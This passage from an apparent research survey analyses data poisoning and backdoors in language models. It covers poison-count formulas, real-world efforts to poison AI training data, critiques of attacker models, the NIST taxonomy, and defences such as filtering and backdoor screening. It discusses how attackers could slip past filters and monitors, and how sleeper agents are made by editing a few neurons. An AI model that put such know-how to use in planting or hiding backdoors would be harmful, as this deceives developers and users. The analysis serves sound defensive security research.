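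The researchers express this in a simplified regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are nₚ and n_c, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, also from 0 to 1. The constant a measures how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task, and c measures how hard it is to link it to the trigger. In the researchers' illustration, a is 50 and c is 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to about 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 however many there are.

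The experiments roughly followed this pattern. When the researchers replaced the matching clean examples in the reward-hacking test with general instructions, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 15.7% to 9.7%. With mathematics problems instead, it fell to 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. But the formula does not cover every case. A smaller model from another family learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

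Clean data can also affect whether a backdoor appears without its trigger. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors appeared in at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The model had learned the harmful command but often used it without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

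These results are consistent with the finding that 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor at many scales. Pretraining data contain vast amounts of ordinary text without the trigger, and the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues also began with ordinary text. Every run therefore probably contained the necessary contrast, and more clean data could add little. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they studied only two small language models and a small image classifier.

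When a model is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, an outsider may not know whether the clean data provide this contrast. An attacker who tests poison on a surrogate trained with different clean data could wrongly predict whether it will work. The attacker could reduce this uncertainty by also supplying some contrasting examples, as some earlier attacks did to tie a backdoor more closely to its trigger. A developer checking data from an outside supplier faces the same problem. Training a test model on the suspicious examples alone may not reveal a backdoor that they would plant when mixed with the rest of the training data.

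### Why the poisoning rate still matters for general damage

The case for a constant count concerns backdoors. Availability poisoning has to compete with what a model learns from clean data, so the share should matter more. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training length. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

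Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If the exponent a is 1.5, for example, doubling the rate multiplies the damage by about 2.8. The researchers prove that under smooth conditions the exponent would normally be 2, so a small amount of poison would do very little harm. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length. To explain this, they propose a theory in which rare, extreme examples account for much of what a model learns.

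Each comparison kept the amount of training data fixed, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the poisoning rate, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The theory, however, is stated in terms of the poisoned share of the data. Halder and colleagues also used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure a general loss of quality.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

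A false web page can quickly change a chatbot's answers without affecting its training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, the chatbots probably found the page through live web search rather than through poisoned training data, since developers do not normally train and release a new model within a day.

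Other people openly intend to affect training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes opponents of AI who want to feed future models bad information to make them less useful. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, relies on website owners to hide links to its faulty material in their pages. Futurism reported that it was unclear how widely website owners would adopt it.

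According to Red Hot Cyber, the idea for Poison Fountain drew largely on Anthropic's research from the previous October, which found that a small number of documents can affect a model. But that research planted a specific response to a trigger, while Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, so the finding that 250 documents are enough does not apply to it.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* traced 564 documents to Poison Fountain and two similar tools, which is more than twice 250. But the documents were not built around a common trigger and make up a tiny share of Common Crawl, and the study did not show that they had harmed any model.

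## 2018 to 2026: Criticism of the attacker model and its fit to web-scale backdoors

Critics of adversarial machine learning argue that researchers have assumed attackers with too much knowledge and access, and that few real attackers train surrogate models or compute gradients. People who feed faulty text to web crawlers do neither. Suciu and colleagues made a related point in 2018, when their FAIL experiments showed that poisoning can fail badly if the attacker does not know a malware detector's features. These critics mostly still describe attackers by goal, knowledge and capability, but dispute what researchers assume in each category. The categories fit less well when the attacker only publishes web pages, which a developer may later use to train a language model.

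### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers usually defeat learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against more elaborate attacks. The paper grew out of a seminar that July, where several people from industry said that "real attackers guess".

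The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients or stemmed from adversarial examples, the usual name for inputs altered to fool a model. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognize phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the phishing pages they examined were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that people had known for decades.

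This evidence supports the claim about simple tactics, but it cannot rule out gradient attacks. The sample contained only pages close to the detector's decision boundary, so it would have missed any page that an attacker had altered until the detector confidently accepted it. Biggio and colleagues simulated this kind of attack in 2013, assuming that the attacker wants the lowest possible score. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their paper in 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

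The attackers in the known poisoning cases also seem to have relied on guesswork. Vassilev and colleagues describe three cases in their taxonomy for NIST. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so the attackers could influence them without knowing how they worked.

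*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper, applies the same criticism to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients and usually cannot query it. Its features also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. The paper describes blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks.

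An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, instead of using gradients to calculate which changes look promising. This search is slower, and the attacker still needs either queries to the target or a surrogate to score the candidates.

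### The model and the system around it

A learning model is usually one part of a larger system, and Apruzzese and colleagues want the attacker model to describe all of it. Their example is Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so a spammer cannot easily tell which layer caused it. An attack that fools the deep learning model in a laboratory might never reach that model in practice.

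The 2014 framework can accommodate some of this. Its test of an identity check covered a face matcher, a fingerprint matcher and the rule that combined them, and the attacker's goal was to be accepted by the whole system. But its five headings for the attacker's knowledge all concern a learning component, so an evaluator of Facebook's system would have to add what the attacker knows about the other layers.

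The critics also want attacker models to include the resources an attack takes. They reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Papers on attacks usually counted queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied on their own expertise, and the winners may have saved queries by spending more time.

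The 2014 framework limits what the attacker can change but treats every attack within that limit as free, which can exaggerate the danger. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a training set. At a hypothetical ten cents per page, that would cost $19,000, so an attacker who expected to gain $10,000 would not do it. The framework's objective function could subtract such costs, much as Mei and Zhu's 2015 formulation added the attacker's effort to the quantity to be minimized, but researchers have rarely done this.

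Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This position is compatible with the framework, which allows any level of knowledge, but conflicts with the view that a defence must withstand a fully informed attacker. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author of the paper, later co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, which still classifies attacks by goal, capability and knowledge.

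### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who build AI systems to find out how often the usual assumptions hold. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in an anonymous questionnaire, and 201 answered every question. The researchers used the attacker's knowledge and capability to guide their questions. The table shows what participants said about third-party access.

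| Part of the system | Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs (submitting queries) | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

Perfect knowledge was rare, as only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, gave access to the inputs, with or without access to the model. Query limits also differed from those in research. Most of the black-box evasion attacks in the comparison needed at most 1,000 queries, and more of them needed 100 to 1,000 than fewer than 100. But only 4.8% of participants allowed 100 to 1,000 queries. It was more common to allow none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

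Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker". They also found that the assumptions behind all six kinds of attack they studied, including poisoning, backdoors and evasion, held for some of the systems in the survey, so their criticism is about how often researchers study each setting. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) makes a related criticism. It proposes a set of attacker scenarios for transfer tests because many such tests let the attacker and the defender share the same dataset, class balance and model architecture.

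An attacker may gain more access than a system's designer reports allowing, for example by stealing the model or copying it through queries. In the 2013 PDF experiment, a surrogate trained on 100 files was nearly as useful to an attacker as the target itself. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only the channels practitioners know about and that the real threat may be greater.

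Among participants who said that outsiders could not access their training data, at least 42% used some data from public sources, and for 10% such data made up more than three quarters of the total. Another 47.1% used none. An outsider may be able to change public data at their source without access to the developer's copy. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by others, so they could inherit a backdoor even if their own data were clean.

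The survey provides little information about the pretraining of language models. Most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and the researchers did not invite people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. More than half reported inputs with 10 to 1,000 features, which suggests that many built fairly small models. The results date from 2023 and have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

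### How much poison researchers assumed

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning from the previous 15 years, mostly about computer vision. Grosse and colleagues used this review to count how much of the training data researchers had let the attacker alter. In 13 of 16 papers on availability poisoning, the attacker altered 10–30% of the data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker altered 10–30%, and in the other 12 the attacker altered less. Participants in the practitioner survey seldom reported that 10–30% of their data came from public sources. The share they reported was usually either smaller or much larger.

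Such percentages would be unrealistic for a language model. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens, so 10% would be 26 billion tokens, about 60,000 times as much text as the 250 documents that were enough for their backdoor. The high percentages in earlier papers therefore do not show that backdoors are impractical; many of those papers did not test how little poison would suffice. The criticism is stronger for availability poisoning, because the attacker has to outweigh what the model learns from clean data.

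### What the NIST taxonomy keeps

The 2025 taxonomy treats predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as language models. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They list six capabilities: control over training data, test data, the model, source code and labels (limited or full), and the ability to submit queries. Including control over labels fills a gap in the 2014 framework.

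The taxonomy describes the attacker's knowledge in less detail than work from 2014 did. It replaces the five headings with white-box, grey-box and black-box, and refers to FAIL for finer distinctions within the grey-box category. It justifies white-box tests by the need to examine the worst case, and assumes in them that the attacker knows about any defence. For generative AI, it says in one paragraph that attackers' knowledge varies and refers back to the earlier definitions. However, it expands the list of attacker capabilities to include control over resources, such as web pages that a model reads while answering a request.

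This entry is useful because the same web page can affect a chatbot in two ways. The attacker has used control over resources if the chatbot finds the page through live search, and control over training data if a developer trains a model on it. The journalist who invented the hot dog ranking probably used control over resources.

The three broad levels of knowledge can hide important differences. Vassilev and colleagues call the dictionary attack on SpamBayes white-box, meaning the attacker knew the learning algorithm, features, training data and model. But an attacker who knew only the victim's language could carry out that attack by sending a whole dictionary. Describing the attacker under the five headings would have shown that most of this knowledge was unnecessary. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that researchers use such terms inconsistently, and want each part of the attacker model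 defined precisely.

The taxonomy is also inconsistent about how practical poisoning is. In the part on predictive AI, poisoning is "difficult to mount in the real world" because it requires control over the training process. In the part on generative AI, data poisoning "may be practical" because a small portion of the data can be enough. Both statements are reasonable for their own cases, since outsiders cannot easily add records to a bank's fraud-detection training data, but anyone can publish a web page. However, publishing a page can influence the data without any control over the training process, so the reason given in the first part does not apply to web text.

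### The 2014 scheme applied to web text

Suppose an attacker wants a future language model to behave in a chosen way whenever a trigger appears. The attacker can publish web pages but has no contact with any developer. The 2014 framework would describe this attacker as follows:

| Heading | Item | Entry for the web publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Violation and specificity | Integrity; one behaviour, only when the trigger appears |
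| Knowledge | Training data | The attacker's own pages, but not whether a developer will use them |
| Knowledge | Feature set | The model reads text as tokens; the attacker needs no details |
| Knowledge | Learning algorithm | The model learns to predict the next token; architecture and settings unknown |
| Knowledge | Trained parameters | None, because the model does not exist yet |
| Knowledge | Feedback | None before the model's release |
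| Capability | Influence | Training data; later inputs only if the attacker can also supply the trigger |
| Capability | Class priors | No clear counterpart |
| Capability | Samples controlled | The number of the attacker's pages that reach the training set |
| Capability | Feature changes | No clear counterpart |

The web publisher's goal fits the attacker model easily, but the publisher knows little or nothing about most of the items listed under knowledge. The attacker in the 2014 intrusion detection test also knew little beyond the detector's features. The web publisher does not need to know even the features, because ordinary text works however a particular model represents it.

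An attacker can lack knowledge for different reasons, and these affect a defender differently. A developer can keep the training data secret, which may leave the attacker unsure how much poisoned data to supply. Keeping the architecture secret does little against an attacker who would not have used it. The parameters do not exist until training produces them, so they cannot leak before then.

Class priors have no clear counterpart in web text because it has no classes. The nearest equivalent is the share of documents that contain the trigger. For a rare trigger, the attacker's own pages largely determine that share.

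The limits on how an attacker can change features also don't apply here, because the attacker writes the whole page and the attack works whatever the surrounding text. The attacker is limited instead by a website's moderators, who may delete a comment, and by a developer's filters, which may discard a page.

The attacker model therefore depends mostly on how many samples the attacker controls. The evaluator has to specify whether to count them at publication, after crawling or after filtering, because the attacker chooses only how many pages to publish. The evaluator also has to choose between reporting a poison count and a poisoning rate. If the attack's success depends on the count, as it seems to for simple backdoors, the attacker does not need to know how much other text the developer has. If it depends on the rate, not knowing this may be a real handicap.

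The framework's last step was to calculate the attacker's best available attack, but an attacker who publishes web pages cannot calculate their effect on an unknown future model. The attacker can instead follow a simple rule, such as repeating the trigger together with the desired behaviour, or test the pages on a surrogate model. If an evaluator simulates one such rule and the attack fails, another form of poison may still succeed, as it did in the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues.

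### What the scheme leaves out

The heading "training data" covers what the data contain, but not how a developer collects and filters them. For web text, knowing the process is often more useful to an attacker than knowing the contents. Split-view and frontrunning poisoning both depend on knowing how the developer collects the data, and the attacker in Graf and colleagues' study could also run published filters. This knowledge helps an attacker get more poisoned samples into the training set, so an evaluator who treats knowledge and capability as independent will miss its effect.

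The framework also describes a single round of training. A language model goes through pretraining and several stages of post-training, and other companies may then fine-tune it. Later training may weaken a backdoor, leave it in place or make it more visible, and training on clean data can sometimes strengthen it. An attacker who publishes web pages knows little about these stages and cannot influence most of them. Two attackers with identical entries in the table could therefore get very different results from the same pages.

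The framework also doesn't cover whether anyone will use the trigger. Its "influence" heading covers whether the attacker can change later inputs. Vassilev and colleagues likewise classify backdoor attacks as requiring control over both training and test data. But an attacker doesn't need to control later inputs if the trigger is something users are likely to write themselves, like the company file path in the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues. The attacker just needs to guess well what users will write. In the practitioner survey, 6.6% of participants said that outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% said that outsiders could access both the training data and later inputs. The 4.7% figure leaves out attacks in which the victim supplies the trigger.

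An evaluator could express the missing items as probabilities:

P = c · s · t · a

Here c is the probability that enough poisoned pages reach the training data, s that the backdoor survives all later training, t that the trigger appears in use, and a that the model then shows the behaviour, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. If c is 0.2, s is 0.5, t is 0.1 and a is 0.9, then P is 0.009, or just under 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the overall risk can be small even when the attack success rate is 90%.

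Most backdoor experiments measure only a, or s and a together. The researchers themselves put the poison into the training data and the trigger into the test prompts, which in effect sets c and t to 1. This is a sensible way to study whether a model can learn a backdoor, and is misleading only if readers take the result as the chance of a successful attack. The estimate by Graf and colleagues of how often a comment reaches the training data is a step towards measuring c. Estimates of t will depend on the application, since a trigger that never occurs in a customer service chat may be common in a company's code.

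### Does knowledge still matter?

The blank entries might suggest that an attacker's knowledge no longer matters, which is nearly true for a simple backdoor in a model whose developer accepts most web text. A white-box test of the finished model would not reproduce such an attack.

Filtering makes some knowledge useful to an attacker again, because an attacker who knows which properties a filter rejects can avoid writing pages that have them. The attacks by Koh and colleagues got past known filters on small classifiers in much the same way. Vassilev and colleagues add that methods for removing poison generally work better when it makes up a large share of the data, and that detecting it in a very large body of text may be very difficult. A filter's results on known poison may therefore not predict its results on poison designed to pass it.

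Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a defender's secret is legitimate only if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. A private filter may meet these conditions better than a model's parameters do. A developer can replace a filter before the next training run, and somebody who publishes a page does not quickly learn whether it passed. But an attacker can use published filters as stand-ins for a private one, much as other attackers use surrogate models, and changing the filter does not repair a model that has already learned the poison. How often text that passes a public filter also passes private ones would have to be measured, and probably differs between developers.

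Developers can also screen a finished model for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that this is hard because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Screening methods therefore look for other signs, based on assumptions about the attack. Many of the methods Vassilev and colleagues review rely on the trigger being a fixed pattern, so newer triggers that vary with the input could cause problems for them.

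Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, a model may learn that a rare phrase nearly always precedes a standard legal notice. This connection is harmless, but it has the same form as a backdoor's trigger and response. A defender can look for the backdoor by assuming it is the strongest such connection in the data, but an attacker who knows of this assumption has a reason to make the connection weaker.

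A worst-case test of a filter or screening method still assumes that the attacker knows how it works, but it need not assume that the attacker knows the target model. For an attacker who can only publish web pages, a realistic but demanding test might assume full knowledge of the filters and screening and no knowledge of the model's parameters.

An attacker who knows about a defence may not be able to exploit that knowledge. An attacker can check a page against a known filter on an ordinary computer, but checking whether a backdoor will escape model screening requires training a surrogate model that contains it. The surrogate may differ from the target in its size, clean data and later training. Screening may therefore make attackers depend on surrogates again, which simple backdoors avoid. Neither an attacker nor an evaluator can predict exactly how a much larger model will behave from experiments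 on small ones.

### Attackers who hold the model

Some attackers of language models are close to the opposite extreme from the web publisher. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft discuss attacks on the supply chain for post-training, the datasets and models that developers obtain from others for further training. They warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make coding agents run an attacker's code or do other harm. An attacker who supplies a checkpoint has had access to the model's parameters.

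In terms of the 2014 framework, with the missing items added, the three attackers differ roughly as follows:

| | Publisher of web pages | Supplier of a dataset | Supplier of a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knows only the attacker's own pages | Knows the supplied dataset | Knows all of it if the supplier trained the model |
| Trained parameters | Unknown | Known if the developer starts from a public model | Known, and the supplier can change them |
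| Testing before the attack | On a surrogate | On a surrogate or a likely starting model | On the model itself |
| Number of poisoned samples | Depends on collection and filtering | The supplier chooses, within what a checker would accept | Unlimited, and may be zero |
| Later training | Unknown | Mostly unknown | Unknown |

The supplier of a checkpoint resembles the attacker in the 2017 BadNets study, who trained the network and could set its parameters by hand. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) found that an attacker could edit fewer than ten neurons to turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears. Because this attack changes the parameters directly, the most important entry is the one for trained parameters, which was blank for the web publisher. The poison count, which was the web publisher's most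 important entry, is irrelevant here.

The same example shows why a defence against one attacker may not work against another. Microsoft found that agents built on the most advanced models could detect the edits because the altered parameters looked anomalous. A backdoor from poisoned web text develops during ordinary training and may leave no such isolated change. Filtering web pages, in turn, does not protect against someone who edits a checkpoint afterwards. To choose a test, an evaluator therefore needs to specify how the attacker would plant the backdoor.

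Even the supplier of a checkpoint lacks perfect knowledge, because it may not know how a customer will fine-tune the model, which tools the customer's agent will have or whether anyone will use the trigger. But backdoors can survive fine-tuning and further safety training, so Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat models as untrusted components and design applications to limit the damage from harmful outputs. For example, developers could require a person's approval before a coding agent runs certain commands.
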